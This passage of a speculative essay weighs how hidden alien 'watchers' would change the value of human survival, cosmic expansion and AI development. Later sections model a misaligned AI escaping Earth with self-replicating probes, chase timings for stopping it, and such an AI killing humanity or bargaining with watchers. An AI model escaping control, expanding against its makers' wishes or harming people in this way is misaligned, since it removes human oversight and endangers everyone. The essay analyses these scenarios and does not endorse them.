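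One commenter used an estimate that if humans died out, other civilizations would eventually take about 70 percent of the space we would have reached first. Extinction would then waste only the remaining 30 percent, while an AI that held all of that space and made nothing of value would waste 100 percent, so preventing such an AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction. The commenter assumed that whoever takes space first can keep it, that aliens would use it as well as humans, and that the AI's future would be worth the same as empty space. The ratio falls if the aliens would do less well or the AI's future had some value, and rises if the AI would do active harm.

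When watchers are already in charge, the loss from an AI takeover is usually a smaller multiple of the loss from extinction. In our example, the loss from extinction is 0.007. If an AI killed us, took over the human share and wasted it, the loss would be 0.01, about 1.4 times as much. The two losses would be equal if the watchers took the share back, and the loss from the AI could be far larger if it somehow escaped their limits. The ratio therefore depends on how the watchers would treat such an AI. Another commenter doubted that an AI catastrophe has to produce a single expanding superintelligence, and thought that many kinds would leave room for aliens. That seems sensible, given how little anyone knows about what such a catastrophe would look like.

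### How the answer depends on what one values

Someone who holds the total view, on which each extra good life makes the world better, can use the calculation more or less as it stands. Survival loses most of its relative value but remains a very large good, and a small improvement in the watchers' conduct could rival it. The watchers' own welfare also counts on this view. Vinding raises the possibility that their probes are sentient and spread through much of the cosmos, in which case they could be the most numerous sentient beings anywhere. Even if the probability of this is small, multiplying it by a vast number of probes would make their interests far outweigh ours. Vinding advises treating such calculations with great caution, but someone who holds the total view has no principled way to leave the probes' interests out.

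People who care mainly about those who already exist would hardly need to change their priorities. They never counted the absence of trillions of future people as a loss, so watchers who prevent expansion take away nothing these people valued. Extinction and a hostile AI remain about as bad as before. The watchers add only the harm or benefit they might bring to people now living. But if the watchers can suffer or flourish, a view that covers all existing beings has to include them, though a view limited to existing humans does not.

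Between these positions are people who doubt that adding happy lives is good but care how well future lives go. According to Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the long-term future can matter most even if adding lives has no value, because we might improve the wellbeing of a large population that will exist anyway. Watchers could supply such a population. On this view, human survival might matter little on the cosmic scale, but even a slight influence on how the watchers treat their own people or captives could matter a great deal.

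For those who give priority to reducing suffering, the value of human survival can even be negative. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* gives the pessimistic premise that settling space would probably produce astronomically more suffering than life on one planet or a few. Let *h* be the value of what humans would do with the whole region, *g* the expected value of what others would do with it if we were gone, and *f* the share we would hold. Survival then adds *f* × (*h* − *g*). A pessimist might put *h* at −0.5 and, expecting others to be worse, *g* at −0.8. With a 1 percent share, survival adds 0.01 × (−0.5 + 0.8) = 0.003, which is positive because we keep the others out of our share. If the watchers would leave that share unused without us, *g* is 0 and survival adds −0.005.

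Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a pessimist called Ana, who should become keener to prevent human extinction when she considers who else might settle space, because that alternative looks worse to her. An optimist's conclusion can move either way, depending on whether the others would do harm or merely less good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find the effect on pessimists stronger, but they assume the others would expand. Watchers who keep the region empty reverse that effect, and a pessimist should prefer them to any other neighbours.

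Brauner and Grosse-Holz give pessimists a further reason to want humans to survive: our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. If watchers confined us to 1 percent of the region, we could relieve suffering only there. We could still address all the suffering on Earth and wherever else we were allowed to go, including any that our own machines might cause or undergo. As long as we stay at home, the scale of that suffering does not depend on *f*, so someone with Vinding's values could spend less time on the fate of galaxies and more on what happens here.

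## Alien limits on expansion and whether to accept them

So far we have only assumed what share of the region watchers might allow us. Nobody has announced a limit, so any argument for one has to start from what we observe in the sky.

### Why an untouched galaxy suggests a rule

If watchers are here, somebody can cross interstellar space and has probably been able to do so for millions of years. That is long enough to take planets apart or surround stars with solar collectors across much of the galaxy. Astronomers have found no sign of either, so the visitors apparently chose not to make such changes.

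If the aliens have left the stars around them untouched, an enforced rule explains this better than a shared lack of interest in building. Without a rule, every faction would have had to stay uninterested for millions of years, because one group that liked building could have remade thousands of stars in that time. The rule would probably apply to us too, since it would be pointless if newcomers could ignore it.

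This inference can fail, because a probe whose makers died out would leave the galaxy just as it is, and so would visitors who arrived recently or have no use for large projects.

Robin Hanson reaches a similar rule by elimination in *UFOs* (2021), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. Aliens may be so rare that none are within reach; common but unable to travel between stars or build on a large scale; common and everywhere but all obeying a rule against visible changes; or rare but arising in small clumps, where the first civilization controls the others. Only the last two possibilities put aliens near Earth. A clump needs only one government, but Hanson thinks a rule that everybody obeys would take too large a conspiracy. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) calls this weakness, which the zoo hypothesis shares, the "monocultural fallacy".

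### Hanson's sibling civilization

Hanson's story begins on a planet he calls Eden, where simple life arose through an event he thinks happens about once per million galaxies. At that rate, a second, unrelated origin in our own galaxy would be roughly a million-to-one coincidence, so he explains how two civilizations could arise close together by panspermia, the spread of life between worlds on rocks. Billions of years after life began on Eden, an impact threw out a rock carrying life. The rock drifted for millions of years and reached the nursery where the Sun was forming among thousands of other stars. These stars were packed close together, with many rocks flying around, so life quickly spread to them all.

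The stars then drifted apart, and life evolved separately around each of them. On a planet around one of these stars, a civilization arose millions of years before ours. It looked for its star's siblings, including the Sun, and travelled to them to see whether civilizations would appear there too. That would explain why aliens are here when the rest of the universe looks dead.

To explain why the aliens have left the galaxy alone, Hanson also supposes that they have a strong central government that bans mass expansion and the dismantling of planets and stars. The government might care about nature, want to keep the galaxy easy to regulate, or only be protecting its own position. Erik Geslin, who teaches interactive media in Norway, suggested something close to the first motive when he told Space.com columnist Leonard David that a civilization capable of interstellar travel may have moved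 beyond conquest and ecological self-destruction.

Hanson also tries to explain why the objects in UFO reports are elusive but not invisible. He supposes that the aliens want us to obey the ban, but value something about us that forcing us would destroy. So they try to lead by example. Among social animals, low-ranking members tend to copy high-ranking ones. If the aliens stay close for a long time, show off impressive abilities and never threaten us, we may come to see them as the highest-ranking members of our own group. We might then work out that they live under a ban and adopt it ourselves.

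On this account, the aliens keep quiet because talking would spoil the effect. We would ask about their customs, history and plans, and many of us would hate some of the answers. If they refused to answer a question, we would guess that the truth was bad. A distant government that did not trust its local agents to improvise, or feared that we might win them over, could also approve a policy of silence long in advance.

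Hanson claims only that this story is not crazy. Each of its many steps makes it less likely, but the ban doesn't depend on most of them. Vinding, for instance, thinks visitors from another galaxy are significantly more likely than visitors from the Sun's sibling stars, and visitors from another galaxy could impose the same ban. The status ladder is more fragile. It works only if some of the sightings are real, because people can't imitate beings they have never noticed.

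### Why they might be seen at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks aliens would never behave like this. If they wanted to shape our opinions and had no rule against interfering with us, they could rewrite our brains. If they wanted to leave us alone, we would notice nothing. And if they wanted status, they could get it in better ways than by generating disreputable stories.

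He argues more broadly that known physics would allow aliens to watch us with robots the size of bacteria, so they would never need a craft big enough for a pilot to see. Aliens who wanted to hide would therefore succeed. Aliens who wanted to help and did not care about hiding would have cured cancer, and aliens who wanted neither would have harvested the solar system for matter and energy.

Vinding replies that these three cases leave out plausible motives. Visitors might generally prefer to hide but show themselves when something else mattered more, such as preventing a nuclear war or testing how we react. They might be getting us used to them, as researchers do with wild primates. They might leave the solar system intact because they want to study us, stay hidden from other civilizations or avoid splitting into factions. Vinding also points out that Hanson's aliens want to show gradually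 that they are more powerful, without causing panic or hatred, rather than gain as much status as possible.

Hanson's best argument concerns selection. Aliens who harvest every planet they reach may well be the most common kind, but if they had come here, we would not exist. Any aliens near Earth must therefore belong to the more restrained kind, however rare. This would explain why they have not harvested the solar system, but it does little to support the idea of a status ladder. His aliens have a rule against dominating us, so they would not rewrite our brains, but their chosen method seems to work badly, because decades of reports have lowered the status of the witnesses more than they have raised the status of any aliens.

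If Yudkowsky is right that watchers would stay completely hidden, the ban could still exist. Humans would be worse off than in Hanson's story, because they would have no evidence of where the limit was until they crossed it.

### Quiet expansion and the lone defector

Vinding developed the idea of quiet expansion as an alternative to the "grabby aliens" model by Hanson and colleagues. Grabby civilizations spread fast, visibly remake whatever they reach and stop new civilizations from arising there. Quiet expanders may spread as far without visibly changing what they reach, and they let life evolve until a young civilization starts to become a rival.

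He suggests several reasons for living like this. Staying thinly spread and using little might help a civilization hold together across many star systems. The civilization might want to study younger ones or avoid attracting dangerous strangers. It might also expect other powers to unite against anyone who grabbed too much, just as states leave international waters alone partly because a larger coalition would undo an invasion. He adds that beings more advanced than we are might have reasons we cannot think of.

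One objection is that a single faction that preferred to build could ruin the arrangement by breaking away, growing faster than everyone else and becoming a grabby civilization. Vinding answers that an advanced civilization may be very good at keeping itself stable, that the reasons for staying quiet may also persuade its factions, and that a larger force could chase defectors and stop them from accomplishing much.

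The chase is the weakest part of this answer. Defectors with a ten-year start who travel as fast as their pursuers will never be caught on the way, but they have to stop somewhere to build, and the pursuers will arrive ten years later. Whether ten years is enough to build a defence depends on how fast industry can grow from a seed, which nobody knows. The defectors would do much worse if the quiet civilization already had a probe in every system they could reach. So the rule would be easiest to enforce deep inside old territory, where we would be, and hardest at the frontier.

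In a 2015 post, which Arjun Panickssery has collected in *Our Future*, Hanson considered probes that destroy any planet showing signs of technology. He thought their dominance would be unstable, because some of them would eventually try growing rapidly inside a region they seemed to control. Once one had succeeded, its competitors would have little chance of stopping it. Any faction that enforced a quiet rule would face the same temptation to grow.

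If a quiet rule exists here, however, it has held for a long time despite that temptation. Suppose it has held for 10 million years, or 10,000 periods of a thousand years. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that it will break down in the next thousand years, so humans could not sensibly wait for it to collapse.

If a quiet civilization got here first, the rule also doesn't require different civilizations to think alike. Vinding thinks that civilization could impose its policy across perhaps a billion light years or more.

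### Would faster civilizations crowd out quiet ones?

In a discussion with Vinding, Jim Buhler suggested that natural selection should work against quiet expanders. If being careful and quiet takes resources that a civilization could have used to spread, loud civilizations will spread faster and end up with more of the universe. Another participant suggested that staying unseen might leave a civilization with less energy for expansion, because capturing most of a star's energy changes how the star looks from afar.

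Vinding replied that building collectors also takes resources, and that energy gathered far behind the frontier is hard to deliver to scouts already moving near top speed. He also thought that both kinds of civilization might reach the highest physically possible speed anyway. Buhler granted that the selection effect would be much weaker if civilizations could reach that speed without devoting everything to it.

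The energy figures support Vinding's position. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) considers a 10-kilogram probe. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough for roughly 85 billion such probes. At 99 percent of the speed of light, one second of sunlight would still be enough for about 70 million, before any losses. A civilization could launch on that scale without dimming its star for a significant length of time.

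Quiet civilizations have a more serious weakness when they meet a loud one. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), another post in *Our Future*, Hanson argues that the side with more resources near a battle will usually win, since moving large masses faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light may take far too many resources. A quiet civilization that had left its stars undeveloped would have little to fight with, and Hanson expects the two sides to be "terribly unequal". But he also expects grabby civilizations to be so far apart that our descendants would not meet the nearest one for roughly a billion years. Until then, a quiet power in our region would have only young civilizations like ours to control.

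### How it would hold back a young civilization

Quiet expanders could tolerate a young civilization for most of its history. In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Vinding expects them to take more interest in the young civilization as it nears the limits of technology. If technology has a ceiling, as he expects, every civilization that reaches it will have similar equipment, and an older power's remaining advantage would be having more territory and more machines.

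Vinding estimates that humans could reach the ceiling on computing power within about 250 years if current growth rates continue. An older alien civilization nearby might permanently halt our development before then.

Hanson's aliens would object if we took Jupiter apart, but Vinding's might object if we became their equals, even if we never left Earth. Anyone deciding whether to accept alien limits has to consider both kinds, because a strategy that satisfies one may violate the other.

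### Comply

We could comply with a ban on large visible changes today without giving anything up, because we can't yet make changes that large. Ivliev describes plans by companies including SpaceX for computing satellites in orbit, and a long-range vision of factories on the Moon that would add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of them a year. After a thousand years at the higher rate, the satellites would use 10¹⁸ watts, about one part in 400 million of the Sun's output. Building at a constant rate would therefore not come near breaking the ban for a very long time, but compound growth would. Starting from 1,000 terawatts, an industry that grew by 10 percent a year would, after about 280 years, use as much power as the Sun emits.

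Waiting would also lose little compared with what expansion could be worth. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a thousand-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in a million. People could use the time to investigate whether there is a limit. The delay would matter more to someone who expects to live to see the galaxy, or who needs what space industry could provide.

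Making everyone comply with a limit would be much harder than accepting it. Ivliev argues that even if most advanced civilizations refused to expand, a few would want backups or knowledge badly enough to send probes. Likewise, a single government, company or misaligned AI could break the ban for everyone on Earth, unless the watchers stopped it. People who wanted to obey would have to control who could launch what. Forethought's proposal to put a guard on every probe would be one way to do this, but it would make humans enforcers much like the watchers.

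Some people would accept a limit even if nobody enforced it. Bostrom argues for deference on moral grounds, and others think rapid expansion is unwise in itself. Astronomy's *Why we aren’t alone in the universe — but might as well be* describes the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's view that essentially all civilizations develop cultural and political forces that slow their growth and confine them to a small fraction of the galaxy. If he is right, a ban would forbid only what our descendants would have decided against anyway. A forum post, *Linked decisions an a “nice” solution for the Fermi paradox*, discusses the idea that civilizations that reason alike might each stay home because that choice makes it likelier that the others will too. Its author calls the argument's plausibility questionable. It would also be a poor reason to stay home if watchers were here, since at least one civilization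 would then have travelled.

Nobody knows exactly what we would have to refrain from, so humans could expand in small steps, each going only slightly beyond what had already drawn no response. Hanson's aliens want willing obedience and might break their silence in a dire emergency, so they would have a reason to warn us before using force. The hidden enforcers Vinding describes might have no such reason, and they would still object to our power even if we built modestly.

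Obedience might not protect us for ever either. Critics say quiet expansion fails to explain why humans appeared so early in cosmic history. The grabby model explains it by proposing that loud civilizations prevent later ones from arising. Vinding doubts that we are early, but adds that quiet expanders might also start preventing new life once they met another expanding civilization. They might then lose some of their reasons for leaving resources unused, and could change the terms for humans who had accepted a small share in return for safety.

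### Seek a negotiated share

Humans can negotiate limits on expansion only if there is someone to negotiate with. Vinding notes that people have written a good deal about cooperating with aliens too distant ever to meet, but very little about dealing with aliens who might be nearby. He suggests that researchers start by reasoning about what silent visitors would want, looking for patterns in reports of sightings near nuclear weapons, and pointing better sensors at places where people often report unusual objects. This work would be useful without assuming that anyone is there, though he admits that it may be unlikely to produce clear results.

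If the watchers answered, they might have little freedom to bargain. Hanson's aliens deliberately give their local agents little discretion, and consulting a distant government could take thousands of years. Humans might only be able to accept or reject terms the aliens set long before Earth had a civilization, though knowing those terms would still be better than guessing the limits.

We could do little to threaten the watchers, but we could offer them a few things. We could obey without forcing them to police us. They could also learn from our behaviour what young civilizations are like, although watchers who wanted to see us behave naturally might refuse to talk. In a 2021 post in *Our Future*, Hanson suggested that a living civilization that never became grabby could help two expanding powers coordinate by sending them messages before they met. He also sees a coordinating role for extinct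 civilizations. Watchers expecting such a meeting might want us to survive as a neutral party, unless being under their control made us useless for that purpose.

Humans would struggle most to make a lasting promise. A treaty that gave them one star system in ten would be worthless to the watchers if a later generation ignored it. MacAskill describes an AI that could enforce a constitution for millions of years. This prospect is usually worrying because the AI could preserve a bad regime, but an agreement with a much older power might require something like it. Humans would then have to decide whether a larger share of star systems was worth binding all their descendants, and they would have no equivalent way to bind the watchers.

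Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* reports on a study that uses game theory and the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes to question pessimists' comparison of alien contact with the European arrival in the Americas. Europeans came to subjugate and exploit, but alien explorers might not. If watchers had been here for a long time without taking anything, that would be at least some evidence for this more hopeful view. It would be weaker evidence of how much they would be willing to concede.

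### Expand quietly

Ivliev, an independent researcher, has described how humans might spread across the galaxy while obeying a ban on visible changes. They would need to reach a stage he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", in which AI systems and robots can maintain and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living people. This requires machines that can plan over long periods, mine and process local materials, make at least some of their critical parts, keep computers running for centuries and launch probes to nearby stars. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this stage.

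After that, expansion takes little energy and few launches. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth in nine hours. It would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light years. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within that distance, so sending one probe to each over 10,000 years would require only one launch a year. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

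These probes would carry archives, genomes, instruments and repair equipment rather than settlers. They would sleep for long periods, use little power, transmit rarely, and copy themselves only within fixed limits, with local checks and a way of shutting them down. Ivliev says the launching civilization would keep the authority to terminate each one. That is doubtful at a distance, because an order would take 1,000 years to reach a probe 1,000 light years away. In practice, control would have to depend entirely on the local checks.

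He gives a simple condition for when such backups are rational. Let *V* be the value a civilization places on its own survival and heritage, *p* the chance that a local catastrophe would destroy it if it had no backups, and *c* the cost of the programme. Backups are worthwhile if

*pV* > *c*.

One probe a year would use less than a ten-millionth of humanity's present energy consumption, so even a tiny *p* would be enough. But Ivliev's condition assumes that nobody objects. Let *q* be the chance that launching the probes provokes watchers into destroying us or confining us for good, and suppose that this would lose nearly all of *V*. The condition becomes

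(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

Since *c* is tiny, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the catastrophe we are insuring against (probability *p*) is more likely than the one we might provoke (probability *q*). If *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 2 percent over the same period, we should stay at home.

The size of *q* depends on what the watchers forbid. Small probes that leave planets and stars alone seem compatible with Hanson's ban, and his aliens would presumably have used similar probes themselves. Such probes fit less well with Vinding's limit, because a billion advanced ones would be a rival power even if no one could see them from another galaxy.

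We could not expand in secret either. Quiet probes are hard to see from far away, but watchers inside the solar system would easily see the launches. *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum discussion, describes a civilization that delays building collectors around its stars so that its visible expansion lags behind its real frontier. That might fool a distant rival, but to aliens already watching us it would look like preparation for breaking their limits later. Quiet expansion would therefore be safer if humans openly limited what their probes could become.

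Ivliev himself infers from these numbers that probably no old civilization arose within reach of us. If quiet expansion is so easy, such a civilization would already have sent probes to our part of the galaxy, and we have found none. Vinding starts from the same premise but argues that anyone who can imagine our descendants watching others should find it at least as easy to imagine others watching us. If one civilization sent probes to a thousand inhabited planets at about our stage, we would be a thousand times more likely to live on one of those planets than to be the senders.

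Vinding's comparison applies only to futures in which somebody sends many probes and finds many civilizations, and it doesn't show how likely those futures are. Ivliev's inference holds only if we have searched well enough to notice small, inactive probes, and he concedes that searches for artefacts in the solar system remain underdeveloped. Searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits, as he recommends, would therefore be a sensible first step for anyone planning quiet expansion.

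### Race

The last option is to become strong before anyone enforces a limit. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the possibility of aliens is a reason to speed up AI development. He expects any advanced civilization we meet to be a superintelligence that we could not align with our interests and would have reason to fear.

One reason is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, which holds that civilizations hide because any of them might destroy any other. Naudé presents it as a game. If Earth stays silent, both sides get 0. If Earth broadcasts, an alien civilization can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth −1 and the aliens a small gain, because Earth can no longer threaten them. Since the aliens do best by striking, Earth does best by staying silent. The other reason is competition for resources, which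 could lead an alien AI to colonize our region before we can expand into it.

He concludes that we may need advanced AI to detect such aliens and defend ourselves. He thinks an alien AI may eventually destroy us if we hold back our own AI development, and that advanced AI would give us at least a small chance of surviving. He wants sustained economic growth for the same reason.

Even if all the aliens are far away, the need to prepare for them is a better argument for building advanced AI eventually than for building it quickly. Naudé cites an estimate that we might meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. Getting AI ten years earlier would increase our preparation time by one part in 50 million, but rushing could considerably increase the risk that our own AI destroys us.

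If the aliens are already here, the argument mostly fails. Silence can't hide us, and a decade of faster progress barely narrows a gap of millions of years. The game doesn't fit either, because the watchers have found us and have not struck. Either they gain something from our being alive, or they don't yet consider us dangerous. If they are waiting for the reasons Lane gives, they will strike just before we become a threat, and racing would bring that moment forward. Naudé also repeats other researchers' advice to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, but rapid growth and a crash programme to build superintelligence would make us look like one to anyone watching from nearby.

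A race to escape the limit might still succeed. If there is a technological ceiling, a fast-improving AI might reach it before the watchers acted. If their local outpost is small, as Vinding's one-metre orb would be, humans might have far more matter and energy in the solar system than the watchers do, and Hanson thinks local resources decide battles. But the race would succeed only if watchers who were determined to enforce a limit failed to notice that we were about to escape it, when they would probably be watching most closely.

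The best argument for racing is that complying might leave us with very little. Suppose compliance gives humans a guaranteed 1 percent of the region, while racing gives them all of it with probability *s* and nothing otherwise. Someone who wants to maximize the expected share should race if *s* is above 1 percent. But success requires our AI both to beat the watchers and to share our goals. If an AI built in a hurry has only an even chance of sharing our goals, its chance of beating the watchers has to exceed 2 percent. It is hard to justify that much confidence against an opponent whose abilities we know nothing about.

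The same calculation gives watchers a reason to be generous. If they allowed us a 10 percent share, racing them would be worthwhile only with a better than 10 percent chance of winning, even for a perfectly aligned AI. People who care mostly about those already alive would need much better odds whatever the share, since losing would kill eight billion people and winning would mainly bring galaxies that few of them would ever see.

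## Whether watchers would stop a dangerous AI from Earth

A misaligned AI could break the watchers' rules even if no human chose to. It would seek resources for its own ends and have no reason to honour promises humans had made. Watchers who stopped it would help us only if they acted in time and did less harm than the AI would have done.

### Why they might step in

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane imagines that two groups run an alien civilization's search for others: Defenders, who care mainly about survival, and Explorers, who mainly want to learn. Both would spy on a young civilization. The Defenders would rather be rid of it, but the Explorers would want to keep it, because a living planet goes on producing things worth knowing. Jane Goodall's 60-year study of chimpanzees was long by human standards, and Lane thinks that two millennia of watching Earth might seem very brief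 to such an old civilization. The two groups can agree to watch for as long as the information is worth more than the danger, and to act when it no longer is.

AI could make the danger grow very quickly. Lane imagines a civilization 100 light years away that first learns about us from the signals we send today. The signals would show that we have a violent history, have put weapons in space and are developing AI. By the time they arrived, we would have had another century to work on AI, so the civilization might well assume that we were already a threat. Lane concludes that watching from a distance is too slow, and that the civilization would need a machine near the planet with the authority to act alone. He writes that this machine would "determine this point of unacceptable risk and execute at that time".

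Lane uses "termination" to mean whatever action the watchers think is enough to remove the threat, which may or may not be extinction. A superintelligence that killed its makers would replace them as the threat.

Lane's argument assumes that an advanced civilization's ethics would probably not extend to outsiders and that it would gain little from trading with them. Someone who doubts either assumption should expect less aggressive watchers. Lane also concedes that attacking is risky, since it may reveal the attacker to someone stronger. He thinks the strategy would appeal most to a civilization that believed it was one of the first. A later one might prefer to hide, even if that meant tolerating a fairly dangerous AI.

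Vinding arrives at the possibility of intervention from a different view of technology, in which progress eventually reaches a ceiling set by physics. He thinks such "optimized" futures are plausible, perhaps more than 10 percent likely, because people keep wanting faster and cheaper things even when nobody plans for progress overall. He offers only as a conjecture that an older power would watch a young civilization more closely as it neared the ceiling, and might halt it for good.

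Lane, by contrast, thinks no civilization could ever know that it had found every useful technology. This disagreement affects how much progress watchers would allow. Watchers who knew the limit of technology could estimate how far below it an Earth AI was and wait until fairly late to intervene. Without a known limit, they would want a wide safety margin, because a new mind might discover something they had missed.

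Turchin's *UAP and Global Catastrophic Risks* suggests that tiny alien machines might lie dormant on Earth and destroy any civilization that reaches a dangerous level. Turchin puts this level near the creation of AI and of our own microscopic robots, because we would then be able to find the alien ones, not because we would be rivals. A milder kind of machine would only stall progress by wrecking key technologies, spreading false ideas or intimidating important people, and in extreme cases by causing small disasters that look natural. These ideas come from a long catalogue of possibilities, and Turchin has no evidence for any of them.

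### How long they could afford to wait

Watchers would find it easiest to act before anyone built a superintelligence. Advanced AI depends on a modest number of chip factories and data centres, and even a small outpost could perhaps disable them. But the watchers would learn less by acting this early. Vinding thinks the last stage before a civilization reaches the limits of technology may reveal the most about what it will be like once it matures. The watchers might also ruin a civilization that would never have troubled them.

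If the watchers waited until a superintelligence existed, they would have to stop it before it launched anything. MacAskill estimates that sending craft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. An AI that only wanted to escape would need far less. Launching Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take less energy than humanity now uses in four minutes, not counting losses, so energy would not delay the AI for long. It would still have to design a probe that could build copies of itself and a machine to launch it, and nobody knows how long that would take a superintelligence.

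Watchers might lose their chance to stop a dangerous AI even before a launch. In the discussion under *Hidden universal expansion*, one commenter's "naive default guess" was that a small, technically mature probe would defeat a primitive civilization but could do nothing against one that was almost mature itself. The commenter thought a system with both an AI and a swarm of solar collectors would be unassailable on short timescales. If so, a lone probe that waited for proof that an AI was dangerous could act too late to stop it.

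The commenter also thought an expanding power could secure a system by leaving a couple of thousand tons of observatories and industrial equipment there, which would give it enough of a head start to win any later race to build. Watchers who have been here for a million years have had plenty of time to do that.

After a launch, they would have to chase the probes. Suppose an AI's probe travels at speed *v* and the pursuers leave *T* years later at a higher speed *u*. They catch it after

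*T* × *v* / (*u* − *v*) years.

Pursuers travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light would take 12.5 years to catch a probe that left ten years before them at half the speed of light. But the probe could reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, in less than nine years, before the pursuers had left. If the probe travels at 90 percent of the speed of light and the pursuers at 99 percent, the same head start leads to a chase of a century.

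*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, studies how a civilization could spread between galaxies and considers a speed of half the speed of light for probes with fission engines. In a discussion, one of the two called their assumptions very conservative and expected most realistic designs to be much faster. Another participant thought 50 to 70 percent of the speed of light was a realistic maximum for the whole process of settlement, since probes also have to brake, survive collisions with dust and build copies of themselves.

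A radio message or laser pulse would be faster than any probe. If the watchers notice the launch after *T* years, their warning reaches a star *d* light years away before the probe does as long as

*T* < *d* × (1/*v* − 1),

with *v* as a fraction of the speed of light. For the nearest star, they have 4.2 years to send it if the probe travels at half the speed of light, and about two weeks if it travels at 99 percent. If guards were already waiting at every star, an AI would gain little by escaping.

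The network Lane describes would be good at finding young civilizations but too sparse to recapture a fast AI. It starts with 50 probes that each launch ten more, and after three rounds there is one at the centre of every sphere with a radius of 100 light years. By Ivliev's count, such a sphere contains about 10,000 target systems. Light from an escape could take a century to reach the nearest probe, which at Lane's average speed of 1 percent of the speed of light could need another 10,000 years to get there. Watchers who relied on this network would have to stop the AI before it left Earth.

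The watchers would also have a reason to give no warning. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that with a hundred years' notice of an alien advance, we might rush to build AI, surround the Sun with solar collectors and send out escape ships. The aliens might never catch the fugitives, who could spend billions of years working out how to strike back. A commenter objected that the aliens could take the fugitives' new worlds almost as easily as Earth, with only a minor delay. That seems to overestimate the aliens' advantage if technology has a ceiling, because the fugitives would be as well equipped as their pursuers once they reached it.

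### Which AIs they would stop

The watchers' response would depend on the AI and on the rule they follow. The table compares four superintelligent AIs under the two limits that Hanson and Vinding describe, and with watchers who never act.

| The AI | Watchers who ban large visible changes | Watchers who ban rivals | Watchers who only observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, expands | Stop it if it builds on a large scale | Stop it | Let it go |
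| Aligned with humans, expands | Stop it if it builds on a large scale | Stop it | Let it go |
| Stays at home | Leave it alone unless it dismantles planets | Stop it as it nears their level | Leave it alone |
| Seeks terms | Might allow it a share | Might allow it to exist if it stays weaker | Give no answer |

Watchers would treat a misaligned AI and an aligned one the same way if both expanded. The two would build much the same probes and collectors, because the best designs do not depend on what the builder wants. Vinding similarly says that optimized technology is a plausible result of both human-controlled and AI-controlled futures, and is compatible with a wide range of values.

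If watchers have been reading our communications for decades, they might know better than the AI's makers whether it was aligned. But they would have little reason to care, because an AI that served humans faithfully would be about as safe for them as humans are, and they would know about our wars. We have no way of telling whether they would prefer a misaligned AI with one fixed goal or fear it more. It could keep a bargain for a million years, which no human government can promise, but nothing except that goal would restrain it.

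#### What stopping an AI would do to people

Destroying the AI and its machines would be the gentlest intervention, but people would still have the research and could build another AI, probably within years. To prevent that permanently, watchers would have to keep destroying AIs, supervise human research or get rid of the researchers. Lane's definition of termination covers all of these. Vinding's permanent halt would end human ambitions even if nobody died.

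Even people who care only about those now alive could have reason to oppose a permanent halt. Bostrom's figures are 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If there is a 20 percent chance that the AI kills everybody, going ahead gives an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years, compared with 40 under a halt. The figure of 1,400 is speculative, but going ahead gives a higher average for any figure above 50 years. Many people would reasonably refuse a one-in-five chance of killing everyone whatever the average, and a halt might still allow weaker AI that could improve medicine. Even so, if watchers permanently halted AI, people could lose most of the benefits they had hoped to get from it.

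#### The AI that stays at home

Watchers would be least likely to save humanity from a misaligned AI with no interest in space. Such an AI could kill everyone on Earth without changing the planets or the Sun, so it would not break a ban on large visible changes. Watchers who banned rivals would eventually object, but perhaps only long after humans were extinct.

Lane's watchers might worry about a dangerous AI before it launched anything. Lane points out that a weak society could endanger a strong one by broadcasting the strong society's location to an even stronger one. An AI that had discovered the watchers and worked out where they came from could do this with a transmitter.

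An aligned AI might stay at home because cautious people had told it to, but the watchers would still have to judge whether it would still be there in a thousand years. If the commenter's guess about fights is right, they could not wait until it started to leave, because by then it might be too strong to stop.

#### The AI that seeks terms

An AI could offer guarantees that humans cannot. It could let the watchers inspect its workings and hold later versions of itself to an agreement in the way MacAskill describes for a constitution. Bostrom thinks we should build AI disposed to respect cosmic norms, and his reasons don't depend on anyone being nearby.

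A misaligned AI could also negotiate, and it might agree not to expand to other stars in return for freedom to act as it liked on Earth. Watchers who cared only about enforcing their rule would have no reason to refuse. The deal would protect humans only if the AI or the watchers valued human safety. An AI's willingness to negotiate would not show that it was aligned, because any AI that knew it was weaker than the watchers would have a reason to negotiate.

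The watchers might not respond to a dangerous AI at all. Lane expects them to hide even from civilizations that pose no immediate threat, partly because a civilization that knew about them could learn from their technology and try to find their home. A superintelligence would be better at both than we are.

### Whether people would be safer

Turchin suggests that an unknown intelligence might be more likely to save us from a dangerous AI than we are to save ourselves, even if it probably doesn't exist. That would be true only if our own chances were very poor, because a rescue can't be more likely than the existence of a rescuer. Calculated from Vinding's likelihoods, the probability that a rescuer exists is about 0.4 percent if we can't tell from the record whether anyone has seen truly unusual objects, and 17 percent if people really have seen them. Turchin can be right only if our own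 chance of survival is below whichever figure applies, even if a rescuer would be certain to act.

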